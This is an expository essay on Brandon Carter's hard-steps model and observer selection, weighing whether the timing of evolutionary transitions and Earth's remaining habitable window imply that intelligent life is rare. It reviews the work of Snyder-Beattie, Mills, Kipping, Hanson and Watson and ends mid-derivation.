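# Hard steps and observer selection: does the timing of evolution show that intelligent life is rare?

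## The timing puzzle and Carter's hard-steps model

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues argued in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021) that intelligent life is probably very rare in the universe, even on planets as hospitable as Earth. They based this on the dates of a few major evolutionary transitions, such as the origin of complex cells, and on estimates of how long Earth will stay habitable.

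Their argument extends a statistical model that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Carter supposed that intelligent life depends on a small number of "hard steps". A hard step is an evolutionary change that is necessary for intelligent life and whose expected waiting time is much longer than the planet stays habitable. On most planets, at least one of these steps never happens.

The model is meant to explain why intelligence evolved late in Earth's habitable window, the period when the planet can support complex life. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. The oldest evidence of life is between 4.1 and 3.5 billion years old, and *Homo sapiens* appeared only about 200,000 years ago, so intelligence evolved more than 4 billion years after Earth formed. The Sun is slowly brightening, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that Earth will become unfit for complex life in another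 0.8 to 1.3 billion years. Humans therefore appeared in roughly the last quarter of the habitable window.

The time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is close to the time the Sun's lifetime allowed for it. This is odd because the two have no obvious connection. A star's rate of aging depends on its mass and its supply of hydrogen, while evolution depends on mutation, selection and ecological accident. Intelligence might typically take ten million years to evolve, or ten million billion, and the Sun's lifetime would be the same.

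### Carter's three cases

In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, Carter (1983) compared the Sun's lifetime with the average time evolution would need to produce a scientific civilisation if conditions stayed favourable for ever. Nobody knows that average, so he considered the cases where it is much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, about equal to it, or much longer.

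If intelligence typically evolves in much less time than a star lasts, humans should have appeared on a young Earth, with nearly all of the Sun's life still to come. For example, if it depended on a single random event with an average wait of 100 million years, the chance that the event still had not happened after 4.5 billion years would be e⁻⁴⁵, less than one in 10¹⁹. Carter could think of no particular reason for so long a delay, and he rejected this case.

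Carter set aside rough equality as an unlikely coincidence between unrelated quantities. For example, someone who spreads their belief evenly over twenty orders of magnitude of possible timescales gives only about 3 per cent to those within a factor of two of the star's lifetime. Carter would have taken rough equality seriously only if strong evidence had ruled out the other two cases.

In the remaining case, intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than the star lasts. Carter argued that our having appeared in time does not count against this case, though it seems to, because nobody could have observed anything else. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only places that produce observers can be observed from within. He introduced the general idea with a barn that is losing wheat to either mice or rats. The farmer catches a mouse, but in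 a trap too small to catch a rat. The catch would have been a mouse under either theory, so it cannot decide between them.

In the same way, every civilisation will find that evolution on its planet finished before its star died, however rarely that happens. There is also no reason to expect these lucky planets to have been much luckier than they needed to be, so a typical civilisation should find that evolution took up a large part of the time available, as it did on Earth. Carter concluded that civilisations like ours are probably exceedingly rare, but granted that such an argument cannot be watertight. Its weakest premise is that nothing could have held up a naturally fast process. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) challenge this premise in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, arguing that Earth's surface took billions of years to become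 suitable.

### How the model works

Whether a step is hard depends on both the step and the time allowed. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gave the example of throwing two sixes in a row with an ordinary die, which takes 42 throws on average. A player allowed hundreds of throws is close to certain to succeed, but one allowed only a dozen has about a one-in-four chance.

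Suppose that intelligence requires *n* steps in a fixed order. Once step *i* becomes possible, it happens at a constant average rate λᵢ. Its expected transition time, the average wait if conditions stayed suitable forever, is βᵢ = 1/λᵢ. A step is hard when βᵢ is much greater than *L*, the length of the habitable window.

For a hard step, the chance of success in any short interval is tiny and practically the same early in the window as late. So every set of dates for the *n* steps, provided they come in the right order, is about as probable as any other, with a probability density of λ₁λ₂…λₙ. To get the chance that all the steps are complete by time *t*, multiply this density by the volume of allowed dates. Ignoring order, that volume is *t*ⁿ. Only one of the *n*! possible orderings is the right one, which gives

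P(all *n* steps done by time *t*) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ *t*ⁿ / *n*!

The probability density for the date of the last step is the derivative of this cumulative chance, so it grows as *t*ⁿ⁻¹. (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply the power *n* to the date of the last step, but it belongs to the cumulative chance.) With one hard step, success is equally likely at any moment in the window. With five, the density is sixteen times higher at the end of the window than halfway through.

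Take only the planets where every step succeeded. Their *n* dates behave like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *L* and then put in order. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the expected date of step *m* is

*mL* / (*n* + 1)

and the average time left over after the last step is *L*/(*n* + 1).

These dates do not depend on the rates λ. A step with an expected transition time of 100 Ga and another with 10²⁰ Ga take the same time on average, on the planets where both happen. The economist Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, illustrated this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare cases where all five open within the hour, the average times are 0.0096, 0.075, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, with another 0.24 hours left over. The two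 easy locks take about as long as usual, but the last two take the same average time even though one is ten times harder than the other.

The steps are evenly spaced only on average, though. The gaps in any one successful history vary widely, and Hanson put their standard deviation at no less than about three quarters of the mean. One planet's history can therefore look quite uneven without contradicting the model.

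The same mathematics applies to cancer. A cell becomes cancerous after collecting several mutations, each of which would take far longer than a lifetime to appear in any given cell. As *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) recounts, observations have confirmed the predicted power law in timing, and researchers sometimes use it to infer how many mutations a cancer needs. They can fit the curve to data from many patients, but researchers studying intelligent life have data from only one planet.

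How rare intelligence is depends on the rates that dropped out, because the chance that a given planet completes every step is a product of factors of the form *L*/β. Carter pointed out in 1983 that ten steps, each with an expected transition time a hundred times the window, would reduce the chance per planet to about 10⁻²⁰, low enough to make humanity unique in the visible universe. A single step with an expected time ten billion times the window would be enough to make humanity unique in the galaxy. Dates alone can suggest that there were hard steps, and roughly how many, but not how hard each one was.

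### How many hard steps?

If humanity's arrival at time *t* was the last hard step, and if it came about when the model would lead one to expect, then *t* = *nL*/(*n* + 1). Rearranged, this is

*n* = *t* / (*L* − *t*)

or the time used divided by the time left. Carter took *L* to be the period over which the Sun burns hydrogen steadily, about 10 Ga. With *t* = 4.5 Ga the formula gives 0.8, so about one step. He allowed one or two, and thought three or more increasingly hard to square with so long a future.

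The result surprised Carter. He had expected *n* to be very large, because the fossil record seems to show a long series of advances, with one comparable to the placenta appearing every hundred million years or so. He considered two explanations. An unforeseen change in climate might end Earth's habitable period much earlier than the Sun's fuel supply implied. Or most of the advances might have been unnecessary, and an egg-laying animal could have built a civilisation just as well. Carter preferred the second explanation, but climate science soon supported the first.

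A brightening Sun warms the planet, and warmer rain dissolves silicate rock faster, which draws carbon dioxide out of the air. Plants may run out of carbon dioxide long before the heat kills them. James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield calculated in 1982 that photosynthetic life had 0.1 Ga left. Ken Caldeira and James Kasting raised this to 0.9 Ga in 1992, because plants such as maize can live on much less carbon dioxide than most others. Estimates of about 1 Ga then became common.

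More recent work has again lengthened estimates of the biosphere's future. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, cited evidence that weathering responds only weakly to temperature. In that case carbon dioxide falls much less, and land plants survive until overheating kills them in 1.6 to 1.86 Ga. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model and found that simpler models had overestimated the warming. Their limits range from 1.35 Ga, if weathering is strong and plants need 10 parts per million of carbon dioxide, to 1.87 Ga, if weathering is weak and heat kills the plants. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) concludes that the biosphere probably has at least 1 Ga left, but that random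 swings as large as those of the past billion years would carry a significant risk of an earlier end.

| Basis for the time left | Time left (Ga) | *n* for *t* = 4.5 Ga |
|---|---|---|
| Carter's 1983 window of 10 Ga | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Lovelock and Whitfield, 1982 | 0.1 | 45 |
| Caldeira and Kasting, 1992 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| Common round figure | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, strong weathering | 1.35 | 3.3 |
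| Graham and colleagues, weak weathering | 1.6–1.86 | 2.8–2.4 |
| Highest recent estimates, rounded up | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Published counts of hard steps have changed with climate models' forecasts of how long Earth will remain habitable, and none of the revisions needed a discovery about evolution. In 2008, the Earth scientist Andrew Watson assumed about 1 Ga remained and gave a best guess of four steps in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*. Carter's 2007 paper put the habitable window at about 6 Ga, with five sixths of it used, and accepted anything from four to eight steps. He settled on five if all of human evolution took place on Earth, and six if life began on Mars and travelled here. The newest estimates lower the figure to two or three, and Graham and colleagues note that a longer future may imply fewer hard steps.

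Even a perfect forecast would leave *n* poorly constrained, because the estimate rests on a single date. For a given *n*, the probability density of humanity's arrival is proportional to *n*(*t*/*L*)ⁿ⁻¹. If 1 Ga remains, the actual date is most probable with five steps. It is about three quarters as probable with two or ten steps, and a little under half as probable with one. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) gives four as the best fit, with a 95 per cent range of 1 to 16. The method is therefore too imprecise to establish a single value such as four or six.

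### Choosing the candidates

To narrow the range, researchers look for events that could have been hard steps. A candidate must have been necessary for intelligent life, and it should have happened only once. John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed both tests in 1986 and added that the trait should depend on many genes, so that a lineage could not easily lose it without trace. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, also requires the candidates to be well spaced through Earth's history. By that standard, the several transitions that preceded the first bacteria-like cells cannot all have been hard, because they happened close together at the start.

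Uniqueness matters because of the selection effect. Observers will find that even a hard step happened once, because otherwise they would not exist. They did not need it to happen twice, so independent repeats show that the step was easy. Multicellularity therefore does not qualify as a hard step, since it arose more than 40 times by the count Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite. Some authors make an exception for animals, whose bodies have far more cell types than those of plants or algae, and Carter's 2007 list includes them. Uniqueness is weaker evidence that a step was hard, because other lineages may have taken the same step and died out.

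Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of proposed hard steps. All eight include the origin of life from non-living matter (abiogenesis) and the emergence of humans. Six include the origin of organisms whose cells have a nucleus and mitochondria (eukaryogenesis). Five include photosynthesis that releases oxygen (oxygenic photosynthesis), and four include animal multicellularity.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose abiogenesis, eukaryogenesis, sexual reproduction and intelligence as the hard steps. With four steps in a window of 5.5 Ga that opened 4.5 Gya, the expected dates are 3.4, 2.3, 1.2 and 0.1 Gya. The evidence they use dates life to 3.5 Gya or earlier, eukaryotes to 1.9 to 1.6 Gya, sex to 1.2 Gya or earlier, and intelligence to about the present. These dates match the model fairly well, but its scatter is so wide that a much worse match would also have been consistent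 with it. The third date is also doubtful, because the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes already reproduced sexually. Mills and colleagues therefore count sex as part of eukaryogenesis, which leaves three steps.

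## The case that intelligent life is rare

Earlier users of Carter's model assumed that the steps were slow and used the dates to estimate how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fixed the number of steps and used the dates to estimate the rate of each one. The rarity of intelligent life depends on these rates.

The method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible values of β, the expected transition time of a step. It then reweights each value by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed dates given that value. The resulting distribution is the posterior.

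### What the dates rule out

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that the habitable window opened 4.2 or 4.3 Gya and has a length *L* of 5.2 or 5.8 Ga. They dated the origin of life to 3.8 or 4.2 Gya, eukaryotes to 1.8 Gya, sexual reproduction to 1.2 or 1.7 Gya, and intelligence to the present. If the window opened 4.2 Gya and the later dates for life and sexual reproduction are correct, the four steps took 0.4, 2.0, 0.6 and 1.2 Ga.

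If a step happens at a constant average rate, with an expected transition time of *β*, the probability density for a wait of length *t* is e^(−*t*/*β*)/*β*. For several steps, the densities multiply. Taken alone, this formula gives slow steps a low likelihood, since a step with an expected transition time of 1,000 Ga will almost never happen within 5 Ga. But observers exist only on planets where all the steps happened, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues divided the likelihood by the probability that all the steps finish within *L*.

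The effect is easiest to see with a single step that took 4.2 Ga in a window of 5.2 Ga. The corrected likelihood is then

[e^(−*t*/β)/β] / [1 − e^(−*L*/β)]

| Expected transition time β (Ga) | Likelihood without correction (per Ga) | Likelihood with correction (per Ga) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 4.2 | 0.088 | 0.123 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.192 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.192 |

Both columns practically exclude a step that typically takes a tenth of the observed time, but they differ for slow steps. Without the correction, the typical time that fits best is the observed wait, and anything much slower looks very unlikely. With the correction, the likelihood levels off at 1/*L*, or 0.192, as the step gets slower.

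The same thing happens with more steps. When every β is very large, the numerator is the product of the rates and the denominator is that product times *L*ⁿ/*n*!, so the rates cancel, leaving *n*!/*L*ⁿ. The dates can therefore show that a step was not fast, but only the prior can distinguish a slow step from an astronomically slow one.

### How slow could a step be?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used a log-uniform prior for each step, which gives equal probability to every order of magnitude between two bounds. This is a common way to express ignorance of scale, and it gives the same answer for waiting times as for rates. A prior uniform in waiting time, up to 10¹⁰ Ga, would put 99 per cent of its weight above 10⁸ Ga, while one uniform in rate would favour fast steps just as heavily.

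The prior for each step's expected transition time runs from 10⁻¹⁴ Ga, a few minutes, which is roughly how fast bacteria can double, to 10¹⁰ Ga. Before the dates are included, this prior gives each step about a 39 per cent chance of having an expected transition time longer than 5.2 Ga. The dates then remove most of the fast values but almost none of the slow ones.

The upper bound is the more controversial choice. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defended a high one by pointing out that a transition might need a specific combination of components. If it needs *N* components that can each be in one of two states, the rate falls as 2⁻ᴺ, so 33 components multiply the wait by nearly 10¹⁰. They compared this to a protein of 300 units, which has more than 10²⁸⁵ possible shapes. Searching these at random would take far longer than the age of the universe, even in an ocean full of protein. Real proteins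 fold in seconds because evolution has selected sequences that fold easily, but there was no such selection before life began.

The origin of eukaryotes poses a similar chicken-and-egg problem. The ancestor of mitochondria had to get inside another cell, but only eukaryotes have the machinery that modern cells use to engulf things. The ancestor's genes would also have introduced many stretches of protein-disrupting DNA into the host before it had a nucleus to protect it. Language might have required several genetic variants that were useless separately, though some researchers think natural selection built it gradually.

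These arguments make very long waits conceivable but don't show that they are likely. Carl Sagan criticized an older version of the case for rarity, arguing that many improbable routes to intelligence could add up to a high probability. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues replied that if much easier routes existed, we should expect our own history to have followed one. They acknowledged that their choice of 10¹⁰ Ga was arbitrary.

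### The published result, and a problem with it

For each model, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reported the posterior probability that a planet's chance of completing every step in time exceeds 10⁻², 10⁻¹² and 10⁻²⁴. The last two thresholds correspond roughly to one success among the stars of our galaxy and one among the stars of the observable universe. The table gives their figures for a window of 5.2 Ga, with life at 3.8 Gya and sex, where included, at 1.2 Gya.

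| Steps | Weight | Above "10⁻²" | Above "10⁻¹²" | Above "10⁻²⁴" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | Prior | 42% | 66% | 94% |
| | Posterior | 2.6% | 25% | 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | Prior | 27% | 51% | 84% |
| | Posterior | 0.22% | 5.9% | 30% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | Prior | 18% | 39% | 71% |
| | Posterior | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11% |

On these figures, a planet like Earth would almost never produce intelligence. With four steps, the chance per planet would have an 89 per cent probability of being below 10⁻²⁴, in which case we would probably be alone in the observable universe.

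However, the column headings cannot be right. With two steps, the chance of completing both in the window is lowest when each has an expected transition time of 10¹⁰ Ga, the longest the prior allows. That chance is *L*²/(2 × 10²⁰), or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, yet the table implies that 32 per cent of the two-step posterior lies below 10⁻²⁴.

The likely explanation is a confusion between powers of ten and powers of e, the base of natural logarithms. Thresholds of e⁻², e⁻¹² and e⁻²⁴ (about 0.14, 6 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻¹¹) give the two-step prior weights of 42, 66 and 94 per cent. The thresholds in the headings should give about 48, 96 and 100 per cent. No published correction seems to exist. This check and the estimates below are hand calculations from the paper's formula and prior, so the percentages are approximate.

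With the two-step model and the intended thresholds, about 93 per cent of the posterior still lies below a 1 per cent chance. Only about 20 per cent lies below a chance of 10⁻¹², compared with the 75 per cent implied by the table, and none lies below 10⁻²⁴. With four steps, roughly 80 per cent lies below 10⁻¹² and about 15 per cent below 10⁻²⁴.

The conclusion that intelligence was improbable on Earth therefore still holds. With four steps, the stated prior also makes it likely that we are alone in the galaxy, but not that we are alone in the observable universe. Someone convinced by the combinatorial arguments could reach that stronger conclusion by raising the prior's upper bound. Putting half the posterior below 10⁻²⁴ would take a bound of about 10¹⁴ Ga with four steps, or about 10²⁶ Ga with two. The claim that we are alone in the observable universe therefore depends on the choice of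 upper bound, which the dates cannot determine.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also calculated how low the upper bound must be for intelligence to look reasonably likely. In a three-step model, it must fall to 40 Ga before even 10 per cent of the posterior predicts more than a 10 per cent chance of success. They considered such limits unrealistically strict. But this second table seems to have the same labelling problem. Its two-step bound for a 1 per cent chance is 10⁴·⁸ Ga, which matches a threshold of e⁻². A true 1 per cent threshold gives about 10⁸ Ga, so a sceptic needs a less extreme prior than the table suggests.

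### What evidence would change the result

A second, independent occurrence of a transition would be the most powerful evidence, because it needs no correction for selection. If it could have happened at any point during a period τ, its likelihood is 1 − e^(−τ/β), where β is the expected transition time. (The published formula misplaces τ.) When β is much longer than τ, this is close to τ/β. Finding a second origin of life that could have occurred at any time in the past 3.8 Ga would therefore make an expected transition time of 10¹⁰ Ga billions of times less credible than one of 1 Ga.

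Finding that a transition happened earlier than we thought would do much less to show that it was easy. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that even if eukaryotes dated from 3 billion years ago, the expected transition time could still be more than 1,000 billion years. Timing would show that a step was easy only if the step took no more than tens of millions of years. Evidence that life began within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would be enough.

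A fast transition may not show that a step was easy. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) adds catastrophes and evolutionary dead ends to the model, and improbable steps can then occur quickly or in clusters.

A much longer future for Earth would also change the result. If the window were 52 Ga instead of 5.2 Ga, the single step in the earlier example would have a likelihood of 0.019 in the slow limit and 0.088 at β = 4.2 Ga, so the dates would favour the moderate rate by more than four to one. Recent climate estimates imply a much shorter window than 52 Ga. Extending Earth's future to 1.87 Ga, the top of Haqq-Misra and Wolf's range, roughly halves the slow-limit likelihood of the four-step model.

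Laboratory work could test the argument more directly. Biologists do not know how the first genetic systems evolved ways to correct copying errors, when those errors should have destroyed any system complex enough to correct them. If the model is right, the answers to such puzzles involve very rare accidents. Finding a simple, repeatable route to life or to eukaryotes would count against the model.

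All these tests assume that rates stayed constant. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried a version in which the later steps had to wait for oxygen, which made faster rates more probable without ruling out slow ones.

### Was the origin of life easy?

Scientists have often argued that life must be common because it began so early on Earth. Spiegel and Turner (2011) tested this argument in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, using the kind of correction for observer selection that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues later extended to several steps. If intelligence needs billions of years to evolve after life begins, only planets where life began early will have observers by now, so life's early start on Earth is partly a condition of our being here.

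Spiegel and Turner measured the remaining evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For fast versus slow abiogenesis, the factor is roughly the longest time life could have taken to appear and still left enough time for us to evolve, divided by the time it actually took. The factor was 1.1 with cautious dates and 15 with optimistic ones. It reached 300 only in a hypothetical case where life took 10 million years to appear. They concluded that life's early appearance is some evidence for easy abiogenesis, but that the answer depends mostly on the choice of prior.

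Earlier analyses had to assume how long intelligence takes to evolve. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, estimated that time jointly with the rate of abiogenesis. If abiogenesis and the evolution of intelligence are both slow, their dates fall at random in the habitable window, as in Carter's model. For a window of length *T*, the chance that the earlier date falls within a short time *t* of the start is about 2*t*/*T*. If abiogenesis is fast, an early start is nearly certain, so the Bayes factor for fast abiogenesis is about *T*/(2*t*). Kipping obtained 2.8 using undisputed microfossils and 8.7 using disputed carbon traces in older crystals. The factor is higher if intelligence evolves faster than this calculation assumes.

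Moody and colleagues then estimated in 2024 that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 Gya. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) used that date to raise the factor to 13. It also showed that the factor stays above 10, a conventional threshold for strong evidence, however long Earth remains habitable. But the estimate of the date is recent and may not hold up. At 4.09 Gya, the late end of its 95 per cent range, Kipping's formula gives about 8. Kipping also warned that Earth's early conditions may be rare. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) still found that life's early start does not rule out pessimistic possibilities.

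Even if life starts easily, intelligence may be very rare, because the later steps could be hard. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ran a version of their model with eukaryotes and intelligence as the only steps, and only 1.2 per cent of the posterior lay above the threshold that is labelled 10⁻² but is probably 0.14.

Kipping's 2020 paper also shows how much the conclusion about intelligence depends on the prior. He found only 3:2 odds that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history restarted. He rejected the log-uniform prior because its bounds are subjective and strongly affect the result. Instead he used a prior on the fraction of reruns in which intelligence would evolve, which favours fractions near zero or one. But that prior gives less than a one-in-a-million chance to a fraction below 10⁻¹², so it practically excludes the extreme rarity that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues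 took seriously. The dates cannot show which prior is better.

### The red dwarf prediction

Red dwarfs are small, dim stars that make up about three quarters of all stars and can last a trillion years or more. The chance of completing *n* hard steps grows as *L*ⁿ, where *L* is the length of time a planet stays habitable, so planets around red dwarfs should be far more likely to complete them if they stay habitable that long. Extending the window from 5 Ga to 1,000 Ga multiplies the chance by 40,000 with two steps and by 1.6 billion with four, provided the steps are still hard over the longer period.

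Yet we live around the Sun, not a red dwarf. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argued that if we are typical of intelligent life, red dwarf planets must be at least 10,000 times less suitable than Earth. The cause could be stellar flares or tidal locking, which keeps one side of a planet permanently facing its star. They expected that climate models could test this prediction.

The huge ratios depend on counting civilisations that do not exist yet. The universe is only 13.8 Ga old, so even a planet habitable for all of that time would have a four-step advantage of at most about 60-fold. The ratios also assume that planets stay habitable for as long as their stars last. If a planet's geology stops supporting complex life after 10 Ga, the four-step advantage falls from 1.6 billion to 16.

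*Solar Hegemony* (Kipping 2025) examined these possibilities without assuming any hard steps. Kipping simulated the births and deaths of a million stars and tested how well each hypothesis predicts that we live around a Sun-like star so early in the era of stars. A model in which small stars never produce observers predicted this about 1,600 times better than luck. A model with only short-lived planets did about 33 times worse than the small-star model, because it does not explain why our star is not a red dwarf. His most cautious limit, at about 95 per cent confidence, was that stars below 0.34 solar masses have no observers, which excludes about two thirds of all stars.

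Kipping cautioned that the factor of 1,600 measures how far the evidence should shift someone's opinion, not the probability that red dwarfs lack observers. Someone who was already strongly convinced that all kinds of stars have observers could remain so. Like Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, he assumed that we are typical observers. Brewer and colleagues reached the milder conclusion that life around red dwarfs may be uncommon but could continue far into the future.

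Astronomers have begun to test the prediction with telescopes, without that assumption. Kipping noted that observations of the two innermost planets of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 are consistent with their having no atmosphere, but that the data for a cooler planet in the same system remain inconclusive.

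## The case that slow environmental change explains the timing

Mills and colleagues reject the assumption that the rates of the steps stayed constant. They argue that the air and oceans could not have supported humans for most of Earth's history, or animals and complex cells for about half of it. If each of these appeared fairly soon after conditions allowed, humans evolved late because Earth took a long time to become suitable for them, and no step in their evolution had to be improbable.

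### What the air allowed

The best-documented barrier is oxygen. Earth's air contained almost none until the Great Oxidation Event, between 2.4 and 2.2 Gya. Oxygen then probably stayed at 1 to 10 per cent of today's level for more than a billion years, and it settled near the modern level only about 0.4 Gya. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen. Mills and colleagues conclude that humans could have lived on Earth for only about the last 9 per cent of its history.

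| | Oxygen needed (% of today's level) | When the air had enough | First clear evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotes | 0.001–0.4 | By 2.2 Gya, perhaps earlier | 1.67–1.63 Gya |
| Animals | About 0.1–1, disputed | Disputed, but probably not before 2.4–2.2 Gya | About 0.6 Gya |
| Humans | 53–59 | 0.42–0.40 Gya | 0.0002 Gya |

A lack of oxygen therefore rules out eukaryotes for roughly the first half of Earth's history and humans for the first nine tenths, but it does not account for all of the delay. The oldest eukaryotic fossils date from about half a billion years after the air first had enough oxygen for eukaryotes. There may also have been enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before their first known fossils.

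Some evidence suggests that eukaryotes could not evolve until oxygen was available. Their closest known relatives are microbes called Asgard archaea. According to UT Austin's *A Break in a Longstanding Mystery about Origin of Complex Life*, the Asgard archaea most closely related to eukaryotes live in places with oxygen and have many chemical pathways that use it.

The evidence is less clear for animals. In one experiment that Mills and colleagues cite, multicellular clusters of yeast grew much larger both with no oxygen and at 72 per cent of today's level, but stayed closer to their original size at 27 per cent. A little oxygen might therefore have been worse than none for the first large bodies. But the ancestors of animals, unlike yeast, probably had whip-like tails that could stir oxygen towards them.

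The two earliest candidates, abiogenesis and oxygenic photosynthesis, came before the air had oxygen. Life could not begin until there were oceans, and perhaps not until sterilising meteorite impacts ended. Photosynthetic bacteria may not have been able to evolve until the sea cooled, since some chemical evidence puts the early ocean above 70°C, about the highest temperature their modern descendants can tolerate. But many climate models put it between 0 and 40°C, which would have been cool enough for these bacteria.

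The argument also requires oxygenation to have been likely. Mills and colleagues think it was, once photosynthesis had evolved, because it then needed only time. That might have been about 100,000 years, if the new oxygen simply overwhelmed the gases that consumed it, or hundreds of millions of years, if Earth's cooling interior first had to change the planet's volcanoes and crust. They accept that if oxygenation was improbable, a version of the hard-steps model would survive, with a geological hard step in place of a biological one.

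### Why a step might look unique

When an environmental barrier lifts, biologists would expect several lineages to take advantage. Yet the leading candidates for hard steps each seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues suggest that other lineages may have taken the same steps and left no trace.

Their example is the origin of photosynthesis in plants and algae, which comes from a cell that captured a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists widely treated this capture as a unique event, but the amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* captured a different photosynthetic bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of just three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, but more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would recognise them as a second capture. Some puzzling fossils that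 palaeontologists class as early eukaryotes could likewise come from separate fusions of simpler cells.

A successful lineage may also prevent others from repeating its innovation. Bacteria evolved two ways of using light, one based on chlorophyll and one on a pigment called retinal. The two methods suit opposite sides of a trade-off, so neither group could exclude the other, but together they may prevent a third method from evolving.

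An innovation can destroy the conditions that made it possible. Life probably began in air without oxygen, and photosynthesis later added oxygen to it. Modern humans may have done something similar by taking over the niche of intelligent relatives such as Neanderthals, although researchers dispute whether humans caused their extinction.

*Paulinella* is the strongest of these examples because it is a real repeat, but capturing a photosynthetic bacterium is not one of the proposed hard steps. For those steps, Mills and colleagues show only that repeats could have gone unseen or been blocked. This weakens the evidence that the steps were hard, but it does not show that they were easy. It also does not change the 2021 calculation, which uses the dates of the steps and not their uniqueness.

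Part of abiogenesis may have happened twice. Scientific American reported that researchers argued in a study published in August 2026 that bacteria and archaea became fully alive separately, from a common ancestor that depended on metals in hydrothermal vents. Ryan Whalen of The Debrief quoted Martin, one of the researchers, as describing "one origin of the genetic code, but two origins of life". If that is right, becoming a free-living cell was probably not a hard step. But this is weaker evidence than an ordinary repeat would be, because eukaryotes arose from the union of an archaeon and a bacterium, so observers like us may have needed both origins.

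### Would delays remove the hard steps?

Mills and colleagues say they have not refuted the hard-steps model and offer theirs as a testable alternative. The physicist Paul Davies called the case "far from proven either way" in *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Nautilus, 2025).

Hanson replied to them in *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025). He granted that any one of the steps might have been delayed until the environment was suitable, but he thought such delays left three facts unexplained: the steps are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, the gaps between them are similar in length to the time Earth has left, and nobody has seen another civilisation.

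The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Mills and colleagues calculate that the gaps between the five leading candidate steps average 0.84 Ga, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 Ga. Hard steps would usually be less evenly spaced, with a standard deviation that Hanson earlier estimated to be at least 0.6 Ga. Some authors also chose their candidates partly because the steps were well spaced.

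The similarity between the gaps and the time left is harder to dismiss. If oxygen set the pace of evolution, Carter's puzzle becomes the question of why oxygen took billions of years to build up, rather than ten million or ten trillion. Observer selection could explain this if oxygen usually takes longer to build up than a planet stays habitable. But then most planets with life would never become suitable for intelligence, so intelligence would be rare. Mills and colleagues suggest that other planets may be quicker. That would make intelligence more common, but then Earth's slowness would be a coincidence.

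Snyder-Beattie and colleagues adapted the 2021 model to include a wait for oxygen. In this version, vertebrates could not colonise the land until oxygen rose 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates had colonised the land, 340 million years ago. The two transitions therefore took only 460 and 340 million years, which makes faster rates more likely, but the paper still gives a probability of over 60 per cent that the chance of intelligence is below 10⁻¹². This figure probably has the same labelling problem as the paper's main results. With a true threshold of 10⁻¹², the probability would be roughly 15 to 25 per cent.

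A similar calculation can start from the date when the air became fit for humans, 0.4 Gya. It assumes that everything before then followed automatically from the environment, and that intelligence then had a window of 1.4 Ga, of which 1 Ga remains. After correcting for observer selection, the best-fitting expected transition time is about 0.5 Ga, but this makes our arrival date only about a third more probable than an astronomically long expected time would. So even if the environment explains all of the earlier delay, the last step could still have been extremely hard.

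Watson proposed that a hard step begins a change that takes a long time to transform the planet. In his model, the next hard step cannot happen during this delay. About 0.5 Ga passed between the first oxygenic photosynthesis and the Great Oxidation Event, and at least 1 Ga between the first eukaryotes and the changes that led to large animals.

If the delays add up to Δ, the steps have only *L* − Δ in which to happen. With *n* steps spread evenly over that time, the last one comes at *n*(*L* − Δ)/(*n* + 1) on average. Adding the delays back gives an expected date of

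(*nL* + Δ) / (*n* + 1)

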